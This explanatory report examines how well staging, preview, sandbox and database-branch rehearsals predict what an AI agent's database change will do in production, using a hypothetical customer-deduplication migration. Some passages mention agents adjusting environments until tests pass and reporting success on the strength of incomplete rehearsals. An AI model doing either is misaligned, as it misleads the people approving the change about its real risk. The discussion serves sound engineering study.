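# How well staging and preview environments predict what an AI agent's change will do in production

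## What a rehearsal is and what it is meant to predict

Software companies seldom make a risky change directly in production, the live system their customers use. They rehearse it first, then decide whether to go ahead. In a rehearsal, they carry out or simulate the change outside production to learn its consequences.

The practice is much older than AI agents, but agents now make many of the changes. An agent here is a language model with tools that reads files, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step, often for long periods without human intervention. A coding agent writes and tests code, then submits a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the shared code. An operations agent works on running systems, where it might alter a database, change a setting or restart a server. One agent often does both jobs. Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin, in *How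 agentic software development will change databases*, describe agents that analyse requirements, write code, run tests, deploy the result and then start again on an improved version. According to *Minions*, by the payments company Stripe, people there review and merge more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code.

Agents can also rehearse their changes. When staff at the database company Neon asked Anthropic's model Claude to carry out a migration (a scripted change to a database, usually to its structure), Claude wrote the commands and first applied them to a temporary copy of the database.

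### The kinds of rehearsal

Seven kinds matter for agents. They differ mainly in how much of the real system takes part.

| Kind | What it is | What is real | What is imitated or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | A tool's forecast of what a command would change | The command, and the tool's reading of the current state | The change itself, which never happens |
| Mock | A stand-in that returns prepared answers | The code that calls it | The service, of which the mock has no model at all |
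| Emulator | A program that answers in place of an outside service and keeps state as that service would | The calling code and the form of its requests | The service's behaviour and its records |
| Sandbox | A closed-off space in which an agent can run commands | The agent, its tools and the commands | Whatever lies beyond the barrier |
| Database branch | An isolated, writable copy that shares unchanged data with its parent | The database software, and usually the parent's rows as they stood at the moment of copying | The working system around the database |
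| Preview environment | A short-lived copy of the application for one proposed change | The application's code, including the change | Often the data, the secrets and the size of the machines |
| Staging environment | A long-lived, usually shared copy for final checks before release | The same build, on services of the same type | The customers, and any action that would reach them |

People use these names loosely, "sandbox" most of all. In computer security, a sandbox is a barrier that restricts what an untrusted program can access. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, digital twins (virtual models linked to a physical machine) and supervised trials, so the name alone gives a reviewer little basis for judging the evidence.

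People also use the words "mock" and "emulator" interchangeably. A mock of an email service can return "sent" every time and do nothing else. An emulator stores the message, so a later search finds it. *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of tests for office agents, calls its imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services "high-fidelity mock services". They are emulators in the sense used here, because each has its own database of threads, labels or file permissions that the agent's actions alter. The developers also checked the imitations against responses they had recorded from real accounts.

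Preview environments are usually created and removed automatically. *Review apps*, from the code-hosting company GitLab, describes a system that creates one for each branch or merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) and can stop it after a set time. *Compare preview options*, from the hosting company Netlify, now lists an "agent run" as well as a pull request as a starting point for a preview.

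Staging is the most complete of the seven, but it deliberately leaves some things out. Real Python's *staging environment* describes a set-up in which the same build runs in staging and production, and a few settings, such as "LIVE_PAYMENTS=false", indicate which environment the code is running in. Charges, outgoing email and messages to other companies' systems stay off in staging. Teams use it to confirm that the application starts, to let colleagues try it, and to practise migrations on a recent snapshot of production data, which shows how long the downtime will last and whether the rollback works. In Increment's *Center stage* (2017), Alice Goldfuss limited staging to checking "known-unknowns", consequences that people can foresee but have not yet proved. For the rest, Goldfuss relied on partial rollouts such as canary releases, which give a change to a few live users first.

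### Where the ideal of matching environments comes from

The best-known statement of the ideal belongs to the Twelve-Factor App, a set of rules for building web software that the hosting company Heroku introduced in 2011, as Hammons (2025) recounts in *Evolving Twelve-Factor*. The tenth rule, The Twelve-Factor App's *Dev/prod parity*, tells developers to "keep development, staging, and production as similar as possible". It names three gaps to close:

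- Time. Code may wait days, weeks or months between the moment a developer writes it and the moment it reaches production. The rule aims for hours.
- Personnel. Developers write the code and a separate operations team deploys it. The rule wants the same people to do both.
- Tools. A developer may work with SQLite, a lightweight database, while production runs a heavier one such as PostgreSQL. The rule asks for the same type and version everywhere.

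Most of the rule's argument concerns tools. Code that passed its tests in staging can fail in production because "tiny incompatibilities crop up" between the two databases, even when the code uses an adapter meant to hide their differences. O'Reilly's *Environment parity for rapidly deployed cloud-native apps* concludes more generally that a wider gap between environments means less predictability, and adds that teams usually discover the consequences too late.

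Agents change how much each of the three gaps matters. An agent may write a change and apply it within the same hour, which nearly closes the first two gaps but does not narrow the third. Working this fast also creates a need for more copies of the test environment. A developer who tests one migration a day can wait an hour for a realistic database, but an agent that wants to try ten versions of the migration cannot reasonably wait an hour for each. Ten agents sharing one staging environment would also interfere with each other. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) call this way of working "agentic speculation", meaning high-volume and often redundant exploration on the way to an answer.

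Dange, Dragus and colleagues (2026) report in *Lakebase* that Databricks' database service of that name creates and manages more than 10 million databases a day, and that agents create roughly four times as many as people do. An average project has about ten branches, according to Pandis and colleagues, and in about half of the agent-built applications the database's computing power runs for less than ten seconds. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) gives the agents' share as 80% of databases, the same four-to-one ratio, and 97% of the environments for developing and testing databases. Databricks sells these copies, and its customers may not be typical. Many of the databases also belong to throwaway prototypes with no production system. The figures are therefore good evidence that agents use many disposable copies, but much weaker evidence of how often agents rehearse changes to live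 systems.

### Fidelity and isolation

The person about to approve a change wants a rehearsal to show what the change will do. It is natural to judge a rehearsal by how closely the copy resembles the original, because resemblance is easy to inspect. Joseph Graves, a Google engineer, partly uses this standard in *Larger Testing*, where a test system has high fidelity if its programs, configuration, infrastructure and overall layout resemble those of production. *Enterprise Software Service Emulation* (2016) comes closer to what the approver needs by calling an imitation adequate when it is accurate enough for the test scenarios somebody wants to run.

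Fidelity here means how closely a change's effects in rehearsal match its effects in production. An environment's fidelity therefore depends on the change being tested. A preview with a tiny database and no payment system may predict perfectly what correcting a spelling mistake on the home page will do, while a staging environment that matches production except that payments are switched off predicts almost nothing about a change to the refund code.

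The sandbox built for *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents' compliance, accepted queries and returned plausible records, but it handled some queries wrongly. When an agent misspelled a field name, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned the entire database, and the agent carried on as though the filter had worked. When a query used unfamiliar syntax, the sandbox returned an empty list instead of an error, so the agent concluded that nobody matched. Another fault made certain records unreachable by any query. No failing test exposed this fault, and the researchers found it only when they looked for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. They invalidated six pilot runs and discarded a further 45. An agent that rehearsed a deletion in this sandbox would learn very little about which rows the same command would delete in production.

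Isolation is a separate property, meaning that nothing done in the rehearsal can affect production or outsiders. Google's *Continuous Integration* warns that it can be dangerous to let an application built from unreviewed code connect to real production systems. Isolation also saves time. Stripe lets its agents work without asking a person's permission at each step because their machines, which are ready in ten seconds, are cut off from production and the internet.

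Singh and colleagues list fidelity and containment as distinct assumptions, and a rehearsal can have either one without the other. In one of their examples, an agent completes its tasks on simulated websites. This supports the claim that the agent can complete tasks with sandboxed tools, but not that it is safe with real accounts, however secure the simulation was.

Graves observes that the two properties are often "in direct conflict". If a rehearsal is cut off from a live database, a payment provider or an email server, it can't do harm through that connection, but it also can't reveal problems that depend on it.

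Laravel's *Preview environments*, the documentation for a commercial hosting service, describes how customers can make this trade one resource at a time. By default, a preview gets a new database with the same configuration as the original. The customer can choose to share the original database instead, so that the preview works on the same data as the original environment. But then any migration rehearsed in the preview changes that data for everyone, and the changes remain after the preview is gone. Previews also no longer inherit passwords and keys from the environment they copy, which is safer but makes them less like the original. Automations that customers set up before 13 July 2026 may still pass these secrets on.

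The conflict is more severe for some actions than for others. A database branch eases it for stored data, since the agent can read the parent's rows while its own writes stay in the branch. There is no equivalent for a bank transfer or an email to a customer.

### Missed harms and false alarms

A rehearsal can mislead in two ways. A missed harm is a change that passes rehearsal and then does damage in production. The Twelve-Factor App warns about database incompatibilities that cause missed harms. A false alarm is a change that fails in rehearsal but would have worked in production. For example, some applications written in Rails, a web framework, keep their passwords in an encrypted file that can only be read with a master key. Laravel does not copy that key into previews, so a sound change can fail there because the application can't read a password, until somebody adds the key.

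False alarms tend to get fixed because something breaks in the rehearsal and somebody investigates. Missed harms leave no trace in the rehearsal, so a team that improves its environment by repairing whatever fails will remove its false alarms but not its missed harms. The same is true of an agent that keeps adjusting the environment until everything passes.

Some evidence suggests that less realistic test environments tend to miss harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranks safety tests by how realistic their environments are, from recorded logs at the bottom, through imitated and isolated tools, to live websites at the top. Reported rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher in the more realistic tests than in less realistic tests of similar risks. These are different benchmarks, so differences between their tasks may explain part of the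 result, and the comparison concerns agents' conduct in general rather than changes to a particular system.

### A booking company's duplicate customers

In a hypothetical example, a travel booking company has a customer table in which many people appear more than once. The company asks an agent to delete the duplicate records and then add a rule that each email address must be unique. The deletion must come first because the rule can't be added while two rows share an address. Once the rule is in place, the database will reject any new row that repeats an address.

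The agent opens a preview environment with its own copy of the application and a database of customer records. It groups the records that have the same email address, keeps one from each group and deletes the others. It then adds the rule against duplicate addresses, which the database accepts, and the application's tests pass. The agent registers a new customer successfully, then tries to register the same address again, and the database rejects it as intended. After 40 minutes the environment shuts down with no errors in its logs. The agent reports that both steps succeeded and asks for approval to run the same script in production.

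Whoever approves the request is accepting predictions that the script will pick out the right records in production, that bookings and payments attached to a deleted record will stay with the customer they belong to, and that people will still be able to sign up, log in and travel. A false alarm would have taken up an afternoon, but if the rehearsal misses a harm, the company could lose customer records that it may be unable to restore in full.

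## Cloned, sampled and masked data

The booking company's agent tested its script on a database of customer records. How well that test predicts what the script will do in production depends on where the records came from. Teams fill a test database in five main ways.

| Contents | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Empty schema: the table definitions without rows | Misspelt commands, missing tables and columns | Any fault that depends on a row |
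| Seed data: invented rows | Faults that the writer of the rows thought of | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Random sample of production rows | Faults in common kinds of row | Faults in rare rows, and in links between rows |
| Masked copy: production rows with sensitive values replaced | Faults that depend on the number of rows or on unmasked columns | Faults that depend on the replaced values |
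| Full branch: all rows as they stood at one moment | Faults in any row that existed at that moment | Faults in later rows, and in anything outside the database |

### Empty and invented data

On an empty customer table, the agent's script would delete nothing. The database would then accept the rule against duplicate addresses, since there would be no addresses to compare. The test would show only that the commands run and the columns exist.

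Some applications barely work without their data. In *The case for preview environments with production data*, Qualls (2026) writes that a website built with a tool such as WordPress is "a different application" when its database is empty, because its settings, content types and relationships are stored there. Qualls works for Upsun, which sells cloned environments, but the point holds for any software that stores its configuration in database tables.

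Seed data covers only the cases its writer thought of, so an agent that writes its own seed data can repeat its mistakes there. If it assumes that duplicate email addresses always match exactly, it will create exact duplicates, and its deduplication script will handle them correctly. But production may hold "Anna@example.com" and "anna@example.com" for the same person, and the script will leave both in place.

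Invented rows also tend to have the wrong proportions. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer table and assigns each customer a tier based on past payments. Its test queries show that poor thresholds have put almost everyone in the lowest tier, so the agent goes back to an earlier copy and tries new ones. If the table had held ten invented customers spread evenly across the tiers, the agent would have had no reason to change the thresholds.

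### What a sample leaves out

A random sample has roughly the right proportions but few of the rare rows, which are often the ones that break a change. Suppose 40 old customer records have a phone number in the email field, and the agent's script crashes on them. Each of these records has a 99% chance of being left out of a 1% sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The script would therefore pass about two-thirds of tests on such samples, however large the table is.

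A 5% sample would still miss all 40 records about 13% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would need to sample just over 7% of the table.

Duplicates are much harder to catch because both rows of a pair must be in the sample. With a 1% sample, the chance of this for any given pair is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. If the table has 40 duplicate pairs, 99.6% of samples will contain none of them. A 10% sample will miss every pair 67% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching at least one requires sampling about 27% of the table.

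The company can do better by sampling email addresses instead of rows and taking every record that shares a chosen address. Both records in a pair are then included or left out together, so a 1% sample misses all 40 pairs 67% of the time instead of 99.6%. It should also take the bookings and payments that belong to the chosen customers. If it samples each table separately, most of the sampled bookings will belong to customers who aren't in the sample, and the script may fail for a reason that doesn't exist in production.

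Sampling by address works only because the team already knows that addresses matter. The team can do better by searching production for unusual rows and adding them to the sample. Neither method helps with unusual rows of a kind that nobody has thought to look for.

### How masking can remove the fault

Masking keeps all the rows but replaces names, addresses and other sensitive values with invented or vaguer ones. For the booking company, the effect depends on how the masking tool replaces email addresses:

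- If it gives every row a unique invented address, the duplicates vanish. The script deletes nothing, the database accepts the rule and the tests pass. The first real deletion then happens in production.
- If it gives every row the same placeholder, all customers look like duplicates of one another, and the script deletes all but one. This is a false alarm.
- If it always replaces the same address with the same invented one, exact duplicates survive. But "Anna@example.com" and "anna@example.com" become two unrelated addresses, unless the tool converts everything to lower case first.

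Masking can also hide errors in how a script handles missing values. When a database groups rows by email address, it puts all the rows without one in a single group. A careless deduplication script would treat those customers as the same person and delete all but one. If the masking tool gives every row its own invented address, this error won't appear in the rehearsal.

Anonymising data can reduce test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. In *Is Data Privacy Always Good for Software Testing?*, Grechanik, Csallner and colleagues (2010) applied k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others in its identifying details. With k set to 7, coverage fell from more than 70% to less than 30%. One possible reason is that masking can remove the details that distinguish a particular kind of customer, so code meant for those customers never runs. The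 study is old and concerns one method. Coverage is also only an indirect measure of missed faults, although tests cannot reveal faults in code they never run.

Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymizing Test Data in Android*, measured how often anonymising test data hides a known bug. They took 19 bugs in 17 Android apps, each triggered by something a user had typed. They anonymised the typed value and checked whether the app still failed, repeating this 100 times for each setting of each method. When they replaced text with random text, the failure recurred in only 11% to 18% of runs on average. When they kept the punctuation and other special characters, it recurred in 49%. One app crashed on task names with an apostrophe, and keeping the apostrophe reproduced the crash in 99% of runs, up from at most 18%. For numbers and dates, the averages ranged from 38% to 63%. A birthday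 app's crash on 29 February was among the hardest to reproduce, and no method did so in more than 8% of runs.

These rates would be too pessimistic for many database changes. The researchers chose bugs that depended on particular inputs, and each run used the input from a single failure, while a masked table contains many values. Among a million random birthdays, several hundred would fall on 29 February, so a masked copy could expose the birthday bug by chance. But if the tool makes every invented address unique, the copy won't expose bugs that depend on duplicate addresses.

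The obvious remedy is to mask only the data that the change doesn't depend on. Grechanik and colleagues proposed analysing the program to decide where to anonymise data. The booking company could mask names, passport numbers and payment details, and replace email addresses consistently, preserving duplicates, blanks and differences in capitalisation. However, preserving more of these patterns also preserves more information that could identify a customer.

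### Legal limits on copying live data

Companies mask or sample data partly because the law restricts what they may copy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows them to collect personal data only for specified purposes, use only as much as those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how this applies to test databases in a Hungarian case, *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). In April 2018, after a server fault, the internet and television provider Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 a hacker told Digi that he had reached personal data on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the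 test database as proof. By then the copy had served no purpose for nearly 18 months. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. It found that the failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*.

The court did not ban such copies. Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles* explains that the principle that data must serve its original purpose does not necessarily rule out a test database. But a company may copy only the data it needs, and may keep the copy only until it has finished testing and resolved the problem, according to Taylor Wessing's *Recent ECJ judgement lays down rules* (2022).

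A branch that disappears after 40 minutes fits the time limit well. The limit on quantity is harder to apply. The booking company's agent needs every email address to find every duplicate, but it probably doesn't need anyone's date of birth.

The rule for payment cards is stricter. Requirement 6.5.5 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) prohibits companies from using live card numbers in a test environment, unless that environment is inside the protected zone for card data and meets all the standard's applicable requirements. Numbers from expired cards are not automatically safe, because banks often reissue the same number with a new expiry date. If the booking company stores card numbers, it must remove them from the branch or protect the branch as strictly as production.

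Automatic cloning makes these rules easy to break. According to Qualls, Upsun's preview environments receive the parent's data by default, and anyone with the web address can open a preview until the customer restricts access. Masking is also up to the customer, who can add a script that runs during deployment. An agent that opens a pull request could therefore publish a copy of the customer table without anyone deciding to.

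### How a database branch works

A full branch avoids the gaps that sampling and masking create. It is practical because of copy-on-write, a technique that postpones copying until somebody changes something. The details vary between products, but the usual steps are these:

1. **Parent snapshot.** The system records a point in the parent database's history. It copies no rows. In Zhang (2026), *Zeta-Lite*, a description of a small database that runs in a web browser, creating a branch means little more than recording a timestamp.
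2. **Shared pages.** Databases store rows in blocks called pages. When the agent reads from the branch, the system fetches the parent's pages as they stood at the snapshot.
3. **Private writes.** When the agent changes a row, the system stores the new version separately, where only the branch can see it. The branch can't see anything that the parent's users write after the snapshot, either.
4. **Discard or merge.** If the agent deletes the branch, the private changes disappear and the parent stays as it was. If the product supports merging, the agent can instead apply those changes to the parent.

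Cloning a table takes much less time and storage than copying it. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds using about 300 kilobytes, while a full copy took almost two minutes and another 34 GB.

A simpler, long-established way to try a database change is to make it inside a transaction and then undo it. *BranchBench* (Ang et al.) explains why this does not suit agents. A long-running transaction forces the database to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clear away. The transaction also has no lasting name that an agent can use to come back to it. And an agent can return to an earlier point only by discarding everything it did afterwards, so it can't keep two attempts and compare them.

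At Neon, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. A rollback doesn't necessarily mean the agent found a fault, since an agent comparing five designs abandons four of them even if all five work. The figures indicate how often agents try things out on branches, but not how many harmful changes those trials caught.

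### How many branches an agent can use

*BranchBench* tested whether current products can keep up with this style of work. In its five workloads, simulated agents create a branch, change it, run queries to judge the result and sometimes delete it. No product completed all five at full size within the limit of two hours per workload.

The two most capable products, Neon and Dolt, implement branches differently. Neon keeps a log of every change and marks where in the log each branch departs from its parent. It rebuilds pages from the log when someone reads them, and gives each branch its own computing power. Dolt, tested in its PostgreSQL-compatible version DoltgreSQL, stores the database as a tree in which a branch is just a pointer to a root, so creating one is almost instant. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches, partly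 because of network delay, since Neon ran as a hosted service and Dolt ran on the researchers' own machine. But Dolt's reads became between 5 and 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

Neon and DoltgreSQL both failed outright on a simulation that called for 1,000 branches. They were also tested on a Monte Carlo tree search, in which an agent explores a tree of possible actions and spends most effort on the promising ones. Of 1,000 search steps, Neon completed 33 and DoltgreSQL 170. Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at once, while DoltgreSQL ran out of time as its reads slowed down. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the tree search results, concludes that agents need databases designed for branching from the start.

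These failures matter less for rehearsing a single change. An agent testing ten versions of a migration needs ten branches, well within Neon's limit. Neon also completed the workload in which agents diagnosed a failure and deleted every branch after use. It completed only 25 of 100 steps in the software development workload, where agents kept nine in ten branches. Existing products can therefore support many rehearsals if agents delete branches after use, but they can't yet give each alternative its own full copy when an agent searches through hundreds.

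Storage can also be a problem. In the software development workload, Neon used about 43 times as much extra storage as Dolt, though the researchers warn that Neon's storage figures are rough.

When the agents added a column with a default value of "false", PostgreSQL, the database software that Neon runs, recorded the default once, whereas Dolt wrote it into every existing row, which took far longer. A team that tested this change on Dolt before releasing it on PostgreSQL would greatly overestimate how long it takes. The Twelve-Factor App's rule about matching databases therefore applies to branches too.

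### What a full branch leaves out

Even a perfect branch shows the database only as it was when the snapshot was taken. Suppose the booking company gains an average of two duplicate addresses a day, at random times, and releases the change 12 hours after the snapshot. On average, one new duplicate will appear in that time, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The script will handle most new duplicates because they will resemble the old ones. But if a new mobile app went live after the snapshot and stores addresses in a different format, the branch will contain no examples of that format.

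The branch also includes only the database. The company may keep scanned passports in a file store, in folders named after customer numbers, and recent customer records in a cache, a temporary store that reduces database queries. When the script deletes a duplicate record in production, the passport scan remains in a folder named after a customer number that no longer exists, and the cache may keep returning the deleted record. Neither problem appears if the preview starts with an empty cache and no files.

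*Agentic Data Environments* describes an agent that loads a database's structure into a Python program and then explores alternative structures. If the agent branches only the database, the old structure stays in the program's memory, while branching only the program lets experimental changes reach the shared database. Ang and colleagues conclude that a correct branch must include everything the running session depends on, such as open files and the program's memory.

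Ang and colleagues built Checkpoint-lite, a tool that copies both memory and files. In preliminary tests, it copied 1 GB in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. Upsun's clones include network storage, queues and routing as well as the database. Neither approach can copy a service run by another company. For those services, Ang and colleagues suggest versioned interfaces, replayed responses or simulation.

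Other systems that read the data are harder to copy, because the team may not know about all of them. The finance department might match payments to customers by customer number in a spreadsheet, and a partner airline might receive a nightly list of travellers. Both would lose track of a customer whose record the script had deleted. Only the agent and its tests read the branch during the rehearsal, so these failures don't appear. A short-lived branch also won't show what happens when a scheduled job later rewrites the data, or how the script behaves when thousands of customers are using the table at once.

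### Merging after a delay

After the change passes the rehearsal, the company still has to put it into production. Suppose the agent created its branch on Monday morning and a manager approves the change on Tuesday morning. Customers have kept booking in the meantime.

The booking company can't replace the production database with the branch without losing a day of bookings. As Gou and colleagues point out, the live table keeps receiving writes while the agent works, and a swap would silently discard them.

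Their system offers a three-way merge instead, which compares the snapshot, the branch and the live table and combines the changes from the branch and the live table. If the table's rows have a unique key, such as a customer number, the merge reports a conflict only when the row with the same key has been changed in different ways on both sides. The user chooses in advance whether the merge should stop at a conflict, keep the live row or keep the branch's row. Because the merge compares whole rows, keeping the branch's row can also undo an unrelated edit, such as a new phone number that the customer entered on Monday evening.

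A merge can damage data even when it reports no conflicts. Suppose one customer has two records, 120 and 4571. On the branch, the agent moves the old bookings to record 120 and deletes record 4571. Before the merge, the customer books a flight on the live site under record 4571. The booking is a new row in another table, so no row has changed on both sides and the merge reports no conflict. Unless a separate database rule blocks the merge, the flight then belongs to a customer record that no longer exists. The branch and the live database were both sound until the merge combined them.

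The rehearsal couldn't have revealed this, because it didn't include the merge. The agent had tested a script that deletes duplicates from a fixed set of rows. On Tuesday the company merged the script's results with a day of changes that the agent had never seen. *BranchBench* does not show how often such merges go wrong, since its workloads include no other users of the database.

Neon offered no merge when the researchers tested it, so its users have to run the script again on production. Rerunning the script is closer to what the agent rehearsed than a merge is, provided the script searches for duplicates again. If it uses a list of record numbers the agent saved from the branch, it will delete record 4571 on Tuesday even though the customer used that record on Monday.

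The best protection is to repeat the rehearsal on fresh data just before release. Zhang's database has a rebase command that moves a branch's starting point forward to the latest state of the parent. Other products can do much the same with a new branch. Either way, the tests that passed on Monday did not cover the new rows, so the agent has to run them again. If the company then releases the change within ten minutes of the new snapshot, the chance that a new duplicate has appeared in the meantime falls from 63% to about 1.4%.

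## Traffic, scale and concurrency

Even a full, fresh branch of the booking company's database has only one user, the agent. The command that added the rule against duplicate addresses finished immediately in the preview environment. In production, the same command on the same rows can stop the site because everyone else is using the customer table at the same time.

### How one waiting command blocks a table

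Databases use locks to stop commands from interfering with each other. Suppose the booking company runs PostgreSQL, which has eight strengths of lock for a whole table. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, a command that only reads takes the weakest, ACCESS SHARE, and any number of readers can hold it at once. Only the strongest, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, conflicts with it. Adding a uniqueness rule requires that strongest lock, according to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE*. A stoppage can then develop in five steps:

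1. An analyst starts a ten-minute report that reads the whole customer table. It holds the weak lock throughout, and nobody notices, because customers can still read and write.
2. Two minutes later the agent's script requests the strong lock. The report is in the way, so the script waits. By default it will wait indefinitely.
3. A customer logs in, which needs only the weak lock. That is compatible with the report's lock but not with the one the script is waiting for. The design notes in PostgreSQL's source code give the rule: the database grants a request at once only if it conflicts with no existing or waiting request. The log-in therefore waits behind the script.
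4. Every later query on the customer table joins the queue and keeps its database connection while it waits.
5. After eight more minutes the report finishes. The script gets its lock, PostgreSQL checks every row for duplicates, and the customers' queries run only when the script's transaction ends.

Suppose the application sends 200 queries a second to this table through a pool of 100 connections. If a query normally takes five milliseconds, only one connection is busy on average. Once queries stop finishing, they fill the pool in half a second. After that, pages that have nothing to do with customers fail too, because they can't get a connection.

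*Anatomy of Table-Level Locks in PostgreSQL* (Yıldırım Jelinek, 2025) gives an example of the same sequence, in which 30 simple look-ups wait behind one command that needs its lock only briefly.

In January 2015, a change to the structure of a database at the payments company GoCardless took down its API, the interface that merchants' software uses, for 15 seconds (Sinjakli, 2015, conference talk). The engineers had thought the change safe because the tables they were altering were empty, but it also needed a lock on some of the busiest tables, where a slow query was running. To check whether a copy of the data would reveal the problem, they reran the change on a backup from earlier that day, and it finished in a few hundred milliseconds, according to Sinjakli's longer account, *Zero-downtime Postgres migrations*. PostgreSQL has since weakened the lock for that kind of change so that it no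 longer blocks reads, but adding a uniqueness rule still blocks them.

Two outages at the hosting company Railway in late 2025 help show which problems a full-size copy of the database can and can't catch. On 28 October, a change added a column and an index to a table of about a billion rows (Chen, 2025, *Incident Report*). Queries piled up behind the change for about 30 minutes and used every connection, so engineers couldn't log in to cancel it. On 9 December, a change added only an optional column to a table of similar size. It waited behind a long-running query, and the backend was down for about eight minutes (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025, *Incident Report*). The change went through immediately once the query ended.

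A timed rehearsal on a full branch would probably have exposed the October fault, because building the index would have been slow there too. It would have missed the December fault, because the command itself ran quickly and the delay came from waiting.

The October outage may also have depended on how the commands were grouped. Chen attributes it to the index build, but an ordinary index build in PostgreSQL blocks only writes. Adding a column blocks reads as well, and a transaction normally keeps its locks until it ends. If Railway added the column and built the index in one transaction, that would explain why reads also stopped. Yıldırım Jelinek advises against combining commands this way.

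A lock queue won't reliably appear in production either. If the ten-minute report starts once an hour, a script released at a random moment has a one-in-six chance of overlapping with it. A team would have a 40% chance of five clean releases in a row, which could easily convince it that the command is safe.

### Limiting the wait

The agent can rehearse this fault with three connections to the branch. The first opens a transaction, reads the customer table and leaves the transaction open. The second runs the migration, and the third tries an ordinary log-in. If the third hangs, the migration can block the site. The test doesn't need realistic traffic, but the agent has to know about the danger to think of running it.

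The usual protection is PostgreSQL's "lock_timeout" setting, which cancels a command that waits too long for a lock. Sinjakli thinks a team should abandon a release rather than take the application down. Samokhvalov (2021), in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, recommends combining this timeout with retries.

The right limit depends on production traffic. The booking company would receive 400 queries in two seconds, four times what its pool can hold, so its limit would have to be under half a second. The setting limits only the wait for the lock, so it doesn't help if the command gets its lock quickly and then spends 20 minutes checking rows.

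When a check would take a long time, the agent can first build a unique index with PostgreSQL's CONCURRENTLY option, which allows writes to continue, and then turn the index into a constraint. The second step is fast but still needs the strong lock, so it can also cause a queue and should have a time limit.

### Races with live writes

The agent's script deletes the duplicates first and then adds the rule against them. Nothing could happen between the two steps in the preview, but in production somebody may sign up then with an address that already exists, and PostgreSQL will reject the rule because of the new duplicate.

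The ordinary command narrows this gap because, once it is waiting for its lock, new sign-ups wait behind it and can't add duplicates, but the site also stops working. The concurrent build keeps the site running but leaves the gap open for longer. At the booking company's rate of two new duplicates a day, there is about a 4% chance that one will appear during a 30-minute build. If the build finds the duplicate, it fails and leaves behind an "invalid" index, according to the manual passage Robinson quotes in *create index concurrently docs*.

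If the agent has to retry, it must repeat the clean-up each time as well as adding the rule. When the time limit cancels the rule after the clean-up has finished, the waiting sign-ups go through, and they may include two from a customer who pressed the button again when the page froze. If so, adding the rule without repeating the clean-up will fail because of that customer's duplicate sign-up.

Doing both steps in a single transaction creates a different risk, a deadlock, in which two transactions wait for each other and neither can continue. Suppose the script has deleted record 4571 but its transaction is still open. A couple books a trip, and the application updates both partners' records in one transaction. After updating the first, it has to wait for the script before it can update the second, record 4571. The script then requests the strong lock on the whole table and has to wait for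 the couple's transaction. PostgreSQL detects the deadlock and aborts one of the two transactions, but according to its documentation nobody should rely on predicting which one. The documentation recommends taking the strictest lock first. That would prevent this deadlock, but customers would have to wait through the entire clean-up.

A deadlock needs at least two transactions, so an agent that runs its script alone on a branch will never see one.

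### Faults that appear only above a certain size

A scalability bug is a fault that does no harm on a small system but becomes serious as the system grows. Suppose an agent writes a script that finds near-duplicates by comparing every customer record with every other. A thousand records need about 500,000 comparisons, and a million records need about 500 billion. At a million comparisons a second, the smaller job takes half a second and the larger one takes almost six days. The script gives the right answer both times, so a test that checks only its answers will pass.

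Rate limits, which cap how many calls a program may make in a given time, can also go unnoticed in a small test. If the script must call the company's mail system once for each customer, and that system accepts 100 calls a second, a preview with 50 customers never reaches the limit. With a million customers, the calls would take at least 2.8 hours.

A cache can hide how much work the database would have to do without it. Suppose customers make 4,000 reads a second and the cache answers 95% of them, leaving 200 for the database. If the agent's change alters the cache keys for customer records, every read misses the cache at first, and the database receives 20 times its usual load. The preview's cache may be just as empty, but with one user the extra reads take only milliseconds.

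The database may also choose a different query plan, which is its method of finding the same rows. PostgreSQL chooses a plan using statistics about each table. On 24 October 2020, automatic maintenance at GitLab rebuilt the indexes on one table, which changed its statistics. Queries became much less efficient and GitLab.com went down for 69 minutes, according to GitLab's *2020-10-24* (2020). Staff fixed the problem by recalculating the statistics. Rebuilding an index doesn't alter any rows, so comparing the data before and after would not have revealed the fault.

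Agents can cause similar trouble with a routine migration. When a migration changes a column's type, PostgreSQL deletes that column's statistics, and its manual recommends recalculating them afterwards. Without them, PostgreSQL may use a poor query plan, but a test on a 50-row staging table is unlikely to reveal the problem because even a poor plan is fast at that size.

The booking company's new rule adds an index, which adds a little work to every query. When PostgreSQL plans a query, it locks each table involved and all of that table's indexes, as Samokhvalov (2025) demonstrates in *#PostgresMarathon 2-002*. On a heavily loaded system, the extra locks can contribute to what Samokhvalov calls a "performance cliff", unless the application uses prepared statements, which let the database reuse earlier planning. The demonstration doesn't measure how much load it takes to reach the cliff.

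### Overloads that outlast their cause

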